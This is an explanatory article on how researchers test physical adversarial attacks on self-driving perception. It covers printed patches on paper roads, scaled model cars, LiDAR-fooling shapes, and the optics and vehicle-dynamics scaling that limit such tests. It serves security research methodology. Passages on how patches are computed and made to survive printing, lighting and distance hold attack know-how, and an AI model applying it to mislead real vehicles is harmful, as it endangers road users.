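# Scaled Road Models and Printed Patches in Physical Tests of Attacks on Driving Perception

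## Why driving perception is tested with models and printed patches

Driving perception is the software in a vehicle that turns data from cameras, or from LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), into lane lines, signs, objects or steering targets. Most of it consists of neural networks, and researchers have known since 2014 that a carefully computed change to an image can make such a network err. Causing errors in a moving car with a sheet of printed paper is harder, because the pattern has to work through a real lens, in real light, and from a changing viewpoint. Many of the experiments security researchers use to study this are small, such as a road printed on office paper, a toy car with a pattern on its bonnet, or a robot car facing a printed stop sign in a laboratory.

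### From the camera to the steering wheel

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), divide the software of an automated vehicle into three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene. Planning works out where the vehicle is, predicts how other road users will move and picks a path. Control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so a perception error, such as a bent lane line or a missing sign, can affect how the car moves. An earlier survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, treats localisation and prediction as stages of their own and also describes "end-to-end" systems, in which neural networks replace the separate stages.

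Automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, turns camera images into steering in three stages. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied it in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works in more than 80 car models. A neural network finds the lane lines in the front camera's image. A controller then draws a desired path midway between the lines and computes the steering angle needed to follow it. Finally, the actuation stage changes the steering angle by no more than 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step.

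The cap on how far the steering angle can change between frames makes an attack harder. If a pattern on the road misleads the network so badly in one frame that the controller commands 90° of steering, the angle can still change by at most 1.25° before the next frame. At about 72 km/h, this shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, while the car has to drift 0.735 metres to cross the line of a standard highway lane. The pattern must therefore mislead the network in many consecutive frames, at changing distances and angles, before a passenger would notice anything.

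### Adversarial patches, on screen and on paper

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a perception model err, and is one kind of adversarial example. Given a model *f* and an image *x*, the attacker looks for a change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*). *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formulation, in which δ is as small as possible so that a person sees nothing odd. A patch can be conspicuous, with colours as strong as the ink allows, but it has to stay inside one area of the scene, such as a sticker on a sign or a rectangle of road. A program finds the pattern by repeatedly adjusting it to make a model err, usually over many simulated angles, sizes and brightness levels.

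Guesmi and colleagues separate digital attacks, which alter the input data, from physical ones, which alter a real object. The distinction matters for security because an attacker needs access to the car's data to edit pixels, while anyone can reach a road sign. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, break a physical attack into four steps: compute the pattern, manufacture it, capture it with a sensor, and attack the model with the result. A good deal can go wrong during manufacture and capture.

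A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Lamps and daylight change the paper's colour and brightness, the lens blurs the pattern, and the sensor adds noise. The pattern looks compressed when viewed at an angle and covers fewer pixels at a distance. Sato and colleagues name lighting, the printer's colour accuracy and the camera's sensing as the main practical factors for their road patch. They restricted the pattern to greys, recorded how the camera rendered each printed grey, and corrected the patch accordingly. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a patch is fixed once someone has put it up, and its effect then depends on the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings.

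Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared printed and digital patches. They placed a patch printed on ordinary paper in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects, changed one condition at a time, and then imitated the same change digitally. The digital tests reproduced the effects of tilt fairly well but those of lighting badly. Both patches worked when tilted up to about 40° around two axes and failed beyond about 20° around the third, although the digital patch was stronger. When the researchers fixed the camera's exposure and brightened the room until parts of the image turned pure white, the printed patch stopped working, while the digital one worked at every brightness.

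Coloured light produced the largest discrepancy between the physical and digital tests. The detector's mean average precision, a score for how completely and correctly it finds objects, was 0.40 under a real coloured lamp and 0.14 under the closest digital imitation. A lower score means a stronger patch, so the digital version exaggerated the attack. Schack and colleagues put the discrepancy at about 64%. The scene had no road, so that figure should not be applied to cars. The cause probably does apply to them, since a coloured lamp affects paper in more ways than a colour filter affects an image.

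Experiments on detecting vehicles with overhead cameras give clearer examples. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a printed patch four feet square on the roof of a Jeep had no apparent effect on the detector. The other printouts also failed, across several models, resolutions, sizes and types of paper. The printed patches in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) did lower the detector's scores. But the design that worked best digitally was generally not the one that worked best when printed, so a digital test may rank patches in the wrong order.

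### Five kinds of test

Researchers can keep more or less of the physical world in an experiment, and the usual choices form a rough ladder.

The lowest level of testing is the digital overlay, in which software pastes the patch into real photographs. *REAP* (Hingun, 2023) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 14,651 images of road signs.

A simulator runs real driving software but replaces the road, the light, the sensors and the car with computer graphics and a motion model. Researchers can therefore test situations that could not exist on a real street. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) used the simulator CARLA to test a patch on a pedestrian's T-shirt that was meant to pass for a stop sign. The patch failed on a pedestrian of normal size and worked once the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the patch was as big as a real sign.

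A test on a miniature road uses a real camera, ink, paper and light, but replaces the asphalt with a smaller printed surface and usually replaces the moving car with a fixed mount.

A scaled vehicle adds real motion to a test, but it lacks the size, weight and speed of a road car. It can be the object that a detector has to recognise, like the remote-controlled toy cars in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), which drove towards a camera with a printed patch on the bonnet. It can also be a small robot car that drives itself, like the Donkey Car in *Beyond Crash* (2026).

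A full-size test uses a real road vehicle and objects at 1:1 scale. Usually the only substitution is a test site or an empty street in place of a public road with traffic. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for instance, a test vehicle with a front camera approached a printed, altered stop sign from 50 metres away.

The ladder is rough because a single experiment can fit on two rungs at once. Sato and colleagues drove a real Toyota Camry with no patch on the road, and instead injected a recorded attack into the software at the output of the lane-detection network. That trial therefore didn't test the ink, paper or lens, which they had tested separately on a miniature road where nothing moved. The two experiments together cover most of the steps from print to collision, but no single run covers them all, which the researchers list among the limitations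 of their work. Readers of any such study need to check which steps were physical.

### Why researchers build small

Size is one obstacle to testing everything at full scale. In their main digital evaluation, Sato and colleagues used road patches 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. They suggest that an attacker could pose as a road worker and lay such a patch on a public road. They could not do this themselves ethically or legally, and they had no access to a private testing facility, so they printed the road and the patch on paper at a scale of 1:12. A patch representing 4.8 by 12 metres then measures 40 centimetres by one metre. They argue that a paper road still exposes the attack to the effects of lighting, printer and camera, the three factors they wanted to check. The argument is sound for those factors, but speed and vehicle motion need other tests.

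Sato and colleagues ran no complete test with a patch on the ground and a real car driving over it, because they had no test site and OpenPilot would engage on their Camry only from 28 miles per hour, about 45 km/h. They therefore could not run a cautious trial at walking pace, and at 45 km/h a car crosses a 12-metre patch in about one second. Injecting the attack digitally also meant they did not have to block the road while they stuck patches down and cleaned them up.

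In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used scaled models because they had limited money and access to a vehicle. They attacked systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, using 3D-printed objects whose shape, rather than any surface pattern, misleads the software. Early in the project they had a vehicle with a LiDAR and tested a 75-centimetre cube at full size. After they lost access to the vehicle, they tested camera and LiDAR together in the laboratory at a scale of 1:6.67, which reduces a one-metre traffic cone to 15 centimetres. They explain that printing the cone at full size requires an industry-grade machine, and that the small set-up fits a university laboratory's budget.

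Neither team chose the small scale to get better evidence about real roads, but its one scientific advantage is that conditions are easy to vary. With two studio lamps, Sato and colleagues could repeat their paper-road test under 12 lighting conditions. The same constraints limit the field generally. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies in their survey tested attacks on recorded data or in simulators, and only some went on to physical tests. They attribute this to cost, safety regulations and the availability of equipment. They recommend controlled work on test tracks, or hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real components to a simulated environment.

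### Static tests and closed-loop tests

In a static test, researchers record the camera's output or the model's predictions, but neither controls the vehicle's movement. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) kept a QCar, a small robot car made by Quanser, and a printed stop sign still while they recorded the onboard detector's confidence for 15 seconds per configuration. A test can be static in this sense even if the camera is moving. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers used a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h to film a pedestrian. The detector had no influence on the car, so its mistakes could not change the next image.

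In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers or brakes the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position determines what the camera records next. *RACF* (2026) describes trials in which a QCar 2 had to brake for a stop sign, and late braking counted as a failure even if the car eventually stopped. The attack placed a patch over the detected sign region for 0.5 to 3 seconds at a time, apparently by changing the image rather than by attaching a sheet of paper to the sign. A closed-loop test therefore does not always involve a printed patch.

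The loop can weaken or strengthen an attack. A patch that hides a stop sign in some frames may have no effect if the car detects the sign in others and brakes in time, and Shen and colleagues note that object tracking, which links detections across frames, can fill such gaps. But small steering errors can add up until the car leaves its lane, provided the patch keeps working from each new position. A high score in a static test is therefore weak evidence that an attack will change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time and still failed to change how the full system drove. Yet only about a quarter of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed included a test of a whole system, in simulation or with a real vehicle.

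### Controls

A perception model may miss a patched sign for reasons other than the patch. Every experiment therefore needs a benign control, which is the same scene run without the attack to show that the system normally works there. The control is especially important for a miniature, because the model learned from full-size roads and might fail on a paper one even without an attack. Cao and colleagues placed their cones in the area of the paper road where the system detected the unaltered cone most reliably. This makes a miss easier to attribute to the attack, but it also means they tested under the conditions that suited the miniature best.

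A benign control cannot show why a patch works. Any sticker covers part of a sign, and that alone may lower a detector's confidence. An occlusion baseline, a plain patch of the same size, separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), an early study of printed posters that hide people from detectors, used a white poster for this purpose. It also tested one of its own adversarial patches upside down, which changed the orientation but kept the ink, colours and texture the same. The inverted patch performed poorly, which suggests that the attack depended on the particular pattern and not just on a busy texture.

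Comparing an attack patch with a random or plain one shows how much of its effect comes from the computed pattern. On the toy cars, the computed patch succeeded 95.9% of the time and a random pattern of the same size and shape 3.7%, so nearly all of the effect came from the computed pattern. D'Urso and colleagues found a much smaller difference with their printed stop sign. At 30 centimetres, their most effective large patch lowered the detector's confidence by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a plain white square of the same size lowered it by 0.27. About three quarters of the apparent attack could have come from covering part of the sign.

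## What scaling preserves and what it changes

Even good controls cannot show whether a small printed road gives the camera the same picture as a real one. The layout of the image stays exactly the same if the experimenter shrinks every length in the scene by the same factor. Focus, light, ink and gravity follow other rules, but simple calculations can roughly estimate how much each differs from the full-size case.

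### The pinhole rule

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole and lands on a sensor at a distance *f* behind it, the focal length. By similar triangles, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* makes an image of height

*h* = *fH*/*Z*.

In a model at scale ratio 1:*s*, the object has height *H*/*s* and stands at distance *Z*/*s*, so its image has height *f*(*H*/*s*)/(*Z*/*s*). The *s* cancels, leaving *fH*/*Z*, the same as at full scale, so the camera can stay unchanged.

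Sato and colleagues used a 1:12 scale for their paper road. At that scale, a 3.6-metre lane is 30 centimetres wide, a 12-metre patch is one metre long, and a point 7 metres ahead of the car is 58 centimetres from the lens. Cao and colleagues used a ratio of 1:6.67, so a traffic cone 45 centimetres from the sensors represents one 3 metres away.

The camera's position must be scaled by the same factor as the road. When a camera looks straight ahead from a height *c* above a flat road, a point at forward distance *Z* and sideways distance *X* appears *fX*/*Z* to the side of the image centre and *fc*/*Z* below the horizon. If the experimenter shrinks *X* and *Z* but not *c*, the point keeps its sideways position in the image but appears too far below the horizon. At 1:12 scale, a camera 1.2 metres above the asphalt has to sit 10 centimetres above the paper. At 20 centimetres it would record the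 view from 2.4 metres up, roughly that of a lorry driver. Angles need no conversion, so a camera that points 2° downwards in the car should point 2° downwards in the laboratory.

Mounting errors grow with the scale ratio. At 1:12, mounting the camera one centimetre out of place is equivalent to a 12-centimetre error at full size, and the 0.735-metre drift that takes a car over a highway lane line shrinks to about 6 centimetres. The background should also be to scale. A laboratory wall 3 metres from the lens appears as a wall 36 metres down the road, with no sky above it. The wall and the missing sky may both affect the network's output even if the lane is perfect.

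*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used a model road with different scales for width and length. The attack consists of bright stripes inside a shadow, which lane-detection software can mistake for painted lines. In the miniature version, a lamp shone through two slots in a small canopy onto the road, and the researchers moved a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, along it. The scale was 1:8 across the road, where 45 centimetres stood for 3.6 metres, but about 1:30 along it, where 165 centimetres stood for 50 metres.

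The model road was scaled at about 1:8 across its width and 1:30 along its length, and no camera position can reconcile the two ratios. If the lane width sets the scale, the camera records the perspective of a road only 13 metres long. The stripes were 2.2 centimetres wide and 64 centimetres long. At 1:8, the width represents 18 centimetres, while the length represents 19 metres at 1:30 but only 5 metres at 1:8. The difference matters because, in the study's digital tests, all three lane detectors consistently mistook the stripes for lines only when the stripes were more than 10 metres long. The miniature test shows that physical stripes viewed through a camera can cause the error in OpenPilot, but it is weak evidence about how long a stripe has to be.

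### Focus

A real lens collects light through an opening of diameter *A*, and only points at one distance come out perfectly sharp. A lens focused at infinity has its sensor at distance *f*. It brings light from a point at distance *Z* together slightly farther back, at *v* = *fZ*/(*Z* − *f*). The cone of light is *A* wide at the lens and narrows to nothing at *v*, so where it meets the sensor it makes a disc of diameter

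*b* = *A*(*v* − *f*)/*v* = *Af*/*Z*.

This formula contains a distance but no object size, so the scale factor *s* does not cancel when the scene shrinks. Dividing *Z* by *s* multiplies the blur by *s*. For example, with a lens of 4 millimetres focal length and 2 millimetres aperture, a point 7 metres away makes a disc about 1.1 micrometres across. At 1:12 the same point is 58 centimetres away and its disc measures 13.7 micrometres. On a sensor with pixels 3 micrometres wide, the blur grows from less than half a pixel to between four and five pixels across.

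Refocusing the lens on the model sharpens a chosen stretch of road, but the rest stays blurrier than it would be at full scale. For a lens focused at distance *F*, the blur of a point at distance *Z* is approximately *Af*|1/*F* − 1/*Z*|, and both fractions grow *s*-fold in the miniature. If the experimenter focuses the same lens at 58 centimetres, on the near end of the patch, a point 2.5 metres away, which represents 30 metres, has a blur disc of about 10.5 micrometres. On a real road, a lens focused at 7 metres would blur the point at 30 metres by only 0.9 micrometres.

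Photographers of models usually narrow the aperture, because defocus blur is proportional to its diameter, *A*. Fully cancelling the effect of a 1:12 scale would require an aperture 12 times narrower, which would admit 1/144 of the light and increase diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a small opening. For the example lens, a 0.17-millimetre aperture would produce a diffraction disc about 32 micrometres across, larger than the defocus blur it was meant to remove. An intermediate aperture can reduce the total blur, but many small cameras have a fixed aperture.

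An experiment on human vision confirms that the scale of a good model is hard to judge from its geometry but can be judged from blur. Meese, Baker and Summers (2023), in *Blurring the boundary between models and reality*, showed 108 students pairs of railway photographs, one of a real scene and one of a 1:76 model, and asked which was real. The researchers photographed the models at the smallest available aperture, with exposures of several seconds, to limit defocus. The students did better than chance on untreated photographs but made many mistakes. They did significantly worse when the real scene was blurred increasingly above and below the locomotive, as in a close-up. Uniform blur and blur that increased towards the sides did not mislead them as much.

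Defocus in a scaled test can remove fine parts of an adversarial pattern and weaken the attack, but it also softens lane lines and the edges of signs, which may make the system easier to mislead. A control run without the patch reveals this second effect only if the blur is bad enough to cause errors on its own. A more direct check is to photograph a fine test pattern on the paper road and compare its sharpness with that of a full-size pattern at the corresponding distance.

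### Pixels, printer dots and laser points

Each pixel records the average light from a small area of the scene, its footprint. On a surface that faces the camera, the footprint is *pZ*/*f* wide, where *p* is the width of the pixel. With 3-micrometre pixels and the 4-millimetre lens, this width is about 5 millimetres at a distance of 7 metres and 15 millimetres at 20 metres. The footprint is longer on a patch lying on the road, because the camera views the patch at a shallow angle. Its length along the direction of travel is approximately *pZ*²/(*fc*). For a camera height *c* of 1.2 metres, the length is about 3 centimetres at 7 metres and 25 centimetres at 20 metres.

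A road patch with stripes 5 centimetres long would look plain grey from 20 metres away, because a single pixel would average five of them. The detail appears only as the car gets closer. Software that shrinks the camera image before the network receives it makes each pixel cover even more of the road.

A miniature reproduces this loss of detail accurately, except that it adds defocus. At 1:12, the footprint on the paper and the patch are both 12 times smaller. With the example camera, a patch 4.8 metres wide spans about 914 pixels at 7 metres, as does a 40-centimetre print at 58 centimetres. Similarly, a laboratory stop sign 7.5 centimetres wide at one metre covers as many pixels as a 75-centimetre sign at 10 metres, so calling the test "at one metre" would make the task sound much easier than it is.

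Printing scales less well because a printer's dots do not shrink with the scene. At 600 dots per inch, neighbouring dots are 0.042 millimetres apart, equivalent to half a millimetre of road at 1:12. A pixel of the example camera covers about 0.44 millimetres of paper at 58 centimetres, so it cannot resolve single dots. But a typical laser printer makes grey by arranging black dots in small cells. A cell eight dots wide measures 0.34 millimetres, close to the pixel's footprint, and two grids of similar spacing can interfere to produce false bands called moiré. A full-size patch from the same printer would have cells far too small to cause this at 7 metres.

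The same limit applies to printed shapes. Cao and colleagues made their cones with a precision of 380 micrometres, which corresponds to about 2.5 millimetres on a full-size cone. Any finer feature in the computed shape would be missing from the model, but a full-size print with the same precision could include it.

LiDAR scales much as a camera does, because the angles between its laser beams are fixed. If two beams differ by a small angle Δθ in radians, their points are about *Z*Δθ apart on a target at distance *Z*. The Velodyne VLP-16 that Cao and colleagues used has beams 2° apart vertically, so its rows of points are about 1.6 centimetres apart at 45 centimetres. When the researchers scaled the recorded points up to full size, the gap became 10.5 centimetres, the same as on a real cone 3 metres away. The model therefore gets the same number of points as the full-size object.

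Distance errors do not shrink with the model. This type of sensor typically measures distance to within about 3 centimetres, near or far. That is a fifth of the height of a 15-centimetre cone, and multiplying the data by 6.67 turns the error into 20 centimetres. The laser spot does not shrink either, so it covers a larger share of the model than of a real cone. Such noise could hide the features that mislead the detector, or hide the whole cone regardless of its shape.

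The survey *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (2024) describes a typical LiDAR for small robot cars as having a range of 12 metres and an angular resolution of 0.225°. It notes that full-size vehicles carry sensors with much greater range, resolution and data rates. At 1:10 scale, 12 metres represents 120 metres, so the short range is less of a limitation. Scaling does not compensate for the coarse angular resolution, because angles stay the same at any scale.

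### Patches designed to survive a change of scale

Distant patches lose their fine detail, so one response is to compute patterns that depend on it less. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) did this for patches that hide a person from a detector, in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. They explain that when a patch covers fewer pixels, or when software resizes the image, neighbouring colours blend and the fine pattern fades. Their method groups the patch's pixels into larger areas of uniform colour, called superpixels, and adjusts the shapes and colours of these areas while computing the attack.

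The researchers first pasted the patches digitally into photographs of people and measured the detector's average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. The score without a patch was 100 because they treated the detector's own output on clean images as the correct answer. A patch of random pixels lowered it to 92.2, an established adversarial patch from 2019 to 25.0, and two superpixel patches to 22.2 and 16.3. When the researchers grouped the pixels only after computing the pattern, the score was 30.6, worse for the attacker than the 2019 patch. The gain therefore came from including the coarse structure in the computation, not from smoothing a finished patch. Coarser patches, with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, worked poorly.

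The new patches usually had a smaller advantage when transferred to other detectors. YOLOv5x, the largest YOLOv5 version tested, scored 77.8 against the better superpixel patch and 80.7 against the 2019 patch, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The older patch was the strongest against the smaller YOLOv5s, which scored 33.3 with it and 37.7 and 44.2 with the new ones.

For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a digital screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They could therefore swap patches without reprinting anything or asking a person to hold the same pose. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above and below. They recorded the detector's highest score for a person in each frame and averaged these scores over the frames. They used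 a black screen as an occlusion baseline and random noise as a second control.

The superpixel patches beat the 2019 patch at most distances and angles. All the trained patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but the detector also became less confident about cut-outs with no adversarial patch. Several curves had large spikes that distance could not explain, which the researchers suggest came from losses in the camera and ambient light. They described their physical transfer results as "not good enough to be reported". With real people in varied poses, both the older patch and a superpixel patch failed in most positions.

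This is good evidence that distance alone does not predict how well a patch works, and the repeatable set-up makes the comparison between patches fairer than most. It is weaker evidence about printed patches, because a screen emits its own light and avoids the problems of ink and reflection. The cut-outs were also life-sized, so moving the camera away reduced the number of pixels on the patch. A miniature shrinks the object and the distance together, so that number stays the same. If blur does weaken coarse patterns less than fine ones, poor focus in a miniature test would give coarse patterns an advantage, and the test could rank two patches differently from a full-size one.

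### Light, paper and air

The brightness of a surface in a photograph does not depend on its distance, so a paper road needs the same illuminance, or light per square metre, as the real road it represents. Direct sunlight provides roughly 100,000 lux. The brightest of the 12 conditions that Sato and colleagues created with studio lamps was 1,210 lux, which they equate with midday under an overcast sky. Their tests therefore cover twilight and dull weather but not full sun, when deep shadows and overexposed highlights are most likely.

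Brightness made a large difference in the miniature shadow study. With stripes of about 40 lux, the device travelled 63.5 centimetres before OpenPilot mistook one for a lane line. At 757 lux, the error began after about 10 centimetres. The equivalent distances on a real road again depend on the scale ratio chosen, but the brighter stripes caused the error sooner whichever ratio is used.

A lamp also lights a scene less evenly than the sun, which is so far away that its rays are practically parallel and light a whole street evenly. If a small lamp is one metre above one end of a one-metre paper patch, the far end gets only about 35% as much light as the near end, because it is farther from the lamp and the light reaches it at a slant. A pattern computed for even lighting would then have the wrong greys over much of its length. Moving the lamp back or adding a second one reduces the problem.

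Shadows also change. The sun's disc is about half a degree wide, so an edge 3 metres from the road casts a shadow with a soft border about 3 centimetres across. In a 1:12 model, the edge is 25 centimetres from the printed road. A lamp 20 centimetres wide, placed one metre beyond the edge, produces a 5-centimetre border, equivalent to 60 centimetres at full scale. A very small lamp makes shadows too sharp. For an attack made of light and shadow, the softness of the shadows may matter more than the accuracy of the printed road.

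A printed paper road does not fully reproduce the surface of asphalt. A photograph of asphalt shows the brightness of the stones but not their relief, so the tiny shadows between them do not move when the lamp does. Toner and coated paper can also reflect a lamp as a bright streak, whereas dry asphalt scatters light more evenly. A camera 1.2 metres up views the road 7 metres ahead at about 10° to the surface, and this makes the glare worse because most materials become more mirror-like at such shallow angles. A ripple one millimetre high in a paper road represents a 12-millimetre bump, and the joints between sheets add lines that no real road has. Matt paper and a flat backing reduce these flaws.

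Haze has almost no effect in a scaled model. Air scatters light along the whole path to the lens, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. In a mist with a visibility of one kilometre, an object 50 metres away loses about 18% of its contrast. At 1:12 scale, the object is just over 4 metres away and would lose less than 2% in the same mist. To reproduce the full-scale effect, the experimenter would have to make the laboratory mist 12 times as dense.

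Mokhtarian, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that sensing software developed on small testbeds benefits from controlled lighting and clear road markings. On real roads, it has to cope with changing light and with lines that are worn or hidden by snow or rain. A patch that misleads a detector on a testbed may work better or worse outdoors, since bad weather can obscure both the patch and the lines.

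### Two ways to convert speed

Everything so far applies to a single image. Once the camera moves, the experimenter has to choose a speed, and there are two common ways to convert it to full scale. Take a 1:16 model car that drives at 1.4 metres per second. If speed scales with length, it represents a full-size car at 16 × 1.4 = 22.4 metres per second, or about 81 km/h. Under Froude scaling, where speed scales with the square root of length, it represents one at √16 × 1.4 = 5.6 metres per second, or about 20 km/h.

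Scaling by length preserves motion in the image. For a camera with focal length *f* at height *c*, a road point at distance *Z* appears *fc*/*Z* below the horizon. As the car approaches at speed *V*, the point moves down the image at a rate of *fcV*/*Z*². If the experimenter divides *c*, *Z* and *V* by *s*, the factors of *s* cancel and the rate stays the same. One second in the laboratory therefore corresponds to one second on the road, so an ordinary camera takes the right number of pictures during an approach.

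The forces on the car scale differently because gravity is the same in the laboratory as on the road. A car that takes a bend of radius *R* at speed *V* needs a sideways acceleration of *V*²/*R*, and its tyres can supply only a certain fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing both *V* and *R* by *s* also divides the acceleration by *s*, which makes the bend much easier than on the road. To keep the acceleration the same, speed must be divided by √*s* instead. This keeps the Froude number *V*²/(*gL*) constant, where *L* is a typical length such as the wheelbase. William Froude, a naval engineer, used the rule for model ships.

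The table compares the model with a full-size car at each of the two speeds. It assumes a camera that takes 20 frames per second and tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.7.

| | 1:16 model at 1.4 m/s | Full-size car at 22.4 m/s (length scaling) | Full-size car at 5.6 m/s (Froude scaling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames taken while crossing a 12 m patch (75 cm in the model) | 11 | 11 | 43 |
| Sideways acceleration in a bend of 100 m radius (6.25 m in the model) | 0.31 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² | 0.31 m/s² |
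| Shortest braking distance, converted to full size | 2.3 m | 36.5 m | 2.3 m |

The model car's camera behaves like that of a car at 81 km/h, while its tyres and brakes behave like those of a car at 20 km/h. This matters most for tests with stop signs. If a patch delays detection until the model car is the equivalent of 10 metres from the sign, it can still stop in time, but a real car at 81 km/h cannot. Reporting the result as a test at 81 km/h would therefore make the attack look much less dangerous than it is.

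Length scaling suits tests of what the camera records, including passes in which the detector has no control over the car. It may also suit gentle lane-keeping, where tyre forces are small and the path depends mainly on the steering angle. Froude scaling is better for hard braking, sharp turns and anything that involves skidding or rolling, but it speeds up time. At 1:16, a quarter of a second in the model represents one second on the road. The model's camera would need to take 80 frames per second to match a road camera that takes 20, and a processing delay of 100 milliseconds in the model would be equivalent to 400 milliseconds on the road. OpenPilot's steering limit of 0.25° every 10 milliseconds would have to become 0.25° every 2.5 milliseconds.

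*A Methodology to Identify Physical or Computational Experiment Conditions for Uncertainty Mitigation* (2024) gives the engineering terms for these levels of agreement. Geometric similitude means that all lengths are scaled by the same ratio. Kinematic similitude means that corresponding points reach corresponding places at corresponding times, and dynamic similitude means that corresponding forces act on those points. A model car that follows a scaled path at a speed scaled by the length ratio has geometric and kinematic similitude but lacks dynamic similitude.

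### Matching a model car to a real one

Froude scaling deals with gravity, but a car's response also depends on its tyres, mass and steering. Engineers handle all of these together with the Buckingham π theorem, which Edgar Buckingham set out in 1914. *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (2025) explains that an equation linking *n* physical quantities can be rewritten with *n* − *r* dimensionless ones, called π groups, where *r* is the number of basic dimensions, such as mass, length and time. Two systems that obey the same equation and have equal π groups are scaled copies of each other.

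*Using Buckingham's π Theorem for Multi-System Learning Transfer* (2023) uses a vehicle's initial speed *v*, acceleration *a*, steering angle δ and wheelbase *l* to predict where it will stop. With the forward distance *X*, these make five quantities with two basic dimensions, length and time, so they can be reduced to three dimensionless groups: *X*/*l*, *al*/*v*² and δ. For straight braking at a constant rate, *X*/*l* = *v*²/(2*al*), where *a* is the size of the deceleration. Measurements from a small car can then predict the stopping distance of a large one if *al*/*v*² is the same for both. The study used this method so that three vehicles of different sizes could share one database.

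For steering, Brennan and Alleyne (1999), in *A Scaled Testbed for Vehicle Control*, applied the theorem to model cars on the Illinois Roadway Simulator, a treadmill measuring 4 by 8 feet. The belt moved beneath the car, which stayed in roughly the same place while a jointed arm measured its position. They used the "bicycle model", a standard simplification that merges the two front wheels into one and does the same with the rear wheels. It leads to five groups:

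- *L*₁/*L* and *L*₂/*L*, the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, as fractions of the wheelbase *L*;
- *C*₁*L*/(*mV*²) and *C*₂*L*/(*mV*²), in which *m* is the mass and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres, meaning the sideways force they produce per unit of slip angle;
- *I*/(*mL*²), in which *I* is the moment of inertia, the car's resistance to turning about a vertical axis.

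Brennan and Alleyne measured these properties on a model, added weights to adjust its inertia, and compared it with the average of four mid-size cars. The front-tyre group was 0.2698 for both. The rear-tyre group was 0.2698 for the model and 0.2622 for the cars, and the inertia group was 0.2755 for the model and 0.2593 for the cars. The match held for a model speed of about 3 metres per second and a full-size speed of 23.8 metres per second. It covers only motion in the plane of the road, and the researchers had not yet examined roll or pitch.

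Froude scaling can also be derived from the tyre group. To keep *CL*/(*mV*²) constant, the speed must change in proportion to √(*CL*/*m*). If the ratio of tyre stiffness to mass, *C*/*m*, is the same for the model and the real car, speed scales with √*L*, which is Froude scaling. Model tyres seldom meet this condition, so the correct speed for a model depends on its tyres as well as its size.

The choice of scaling rule can greatly change the speed at which a model should drive. In *Development of a Scaled Setup for Experimental Study*, Kumari, Ronald K. and colleagues (2025) matched a 1:10 radio-controlled car to a Rivian R1T, an electric pick-up truck, to study energy use. They calculated a speed ratio of 0.416 and a time ratio of 0.248, so the model should drive at 8.3 metres per second to represent a truck at 20. The wheelbases differ by a factor of 10.7, so length scaling would have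 given 1.9 metres per second and Froude scaling 6.1.

Kumari and colleagues could not match the two vehicles' groups for motor efficiency, moment of inertia and drivetrain friction, and they had to assume typical values for the truck's inertia and for the tyre stiffness of both. After they put the model's efficiency, inertia and drivetrain friction into a simulated truck, the measured and expected energy use still differed by 8 to 25%, which they considered acceptable. A similar error in steering response could determine whether a car under attack stays in its lane, so researchers who test patches would need to measure that error for their own vehicle.

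*Similarity Conditions for Comparing Closed Loop Vehicle Roll and Pitch Dynamics* (Brennan, 2004) extended the method to cars that lean and dip. For these cars, the height of the centre of gravity and the distance between left and right wheels must be in the right proportions to the wheelbase, and the suspension must match too. Brennan's expression for the load on each axle during braking contains the group *gL*/*U*², where *U* is the forward speed. This group is the inverse of the Froude number, and its presence confirms that gravity becomes important as soon as weight shifts between the wheels.

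Brennan also covers parts that have a characteristic frequency, such as steering motors. If ω is that frequency, then ω*L*/*U* must be equal in the model and the real car. The same reasoning extends to a camera's frame rate and to the time a network needs for each image. The slower steering motor on the Illinois models could follow commands up to about 1 hertz, and the faster one up to about 8. With the slower motor, a model could fail to follow a brief false steering command that would move a real car, and the attack would seem to have failed.

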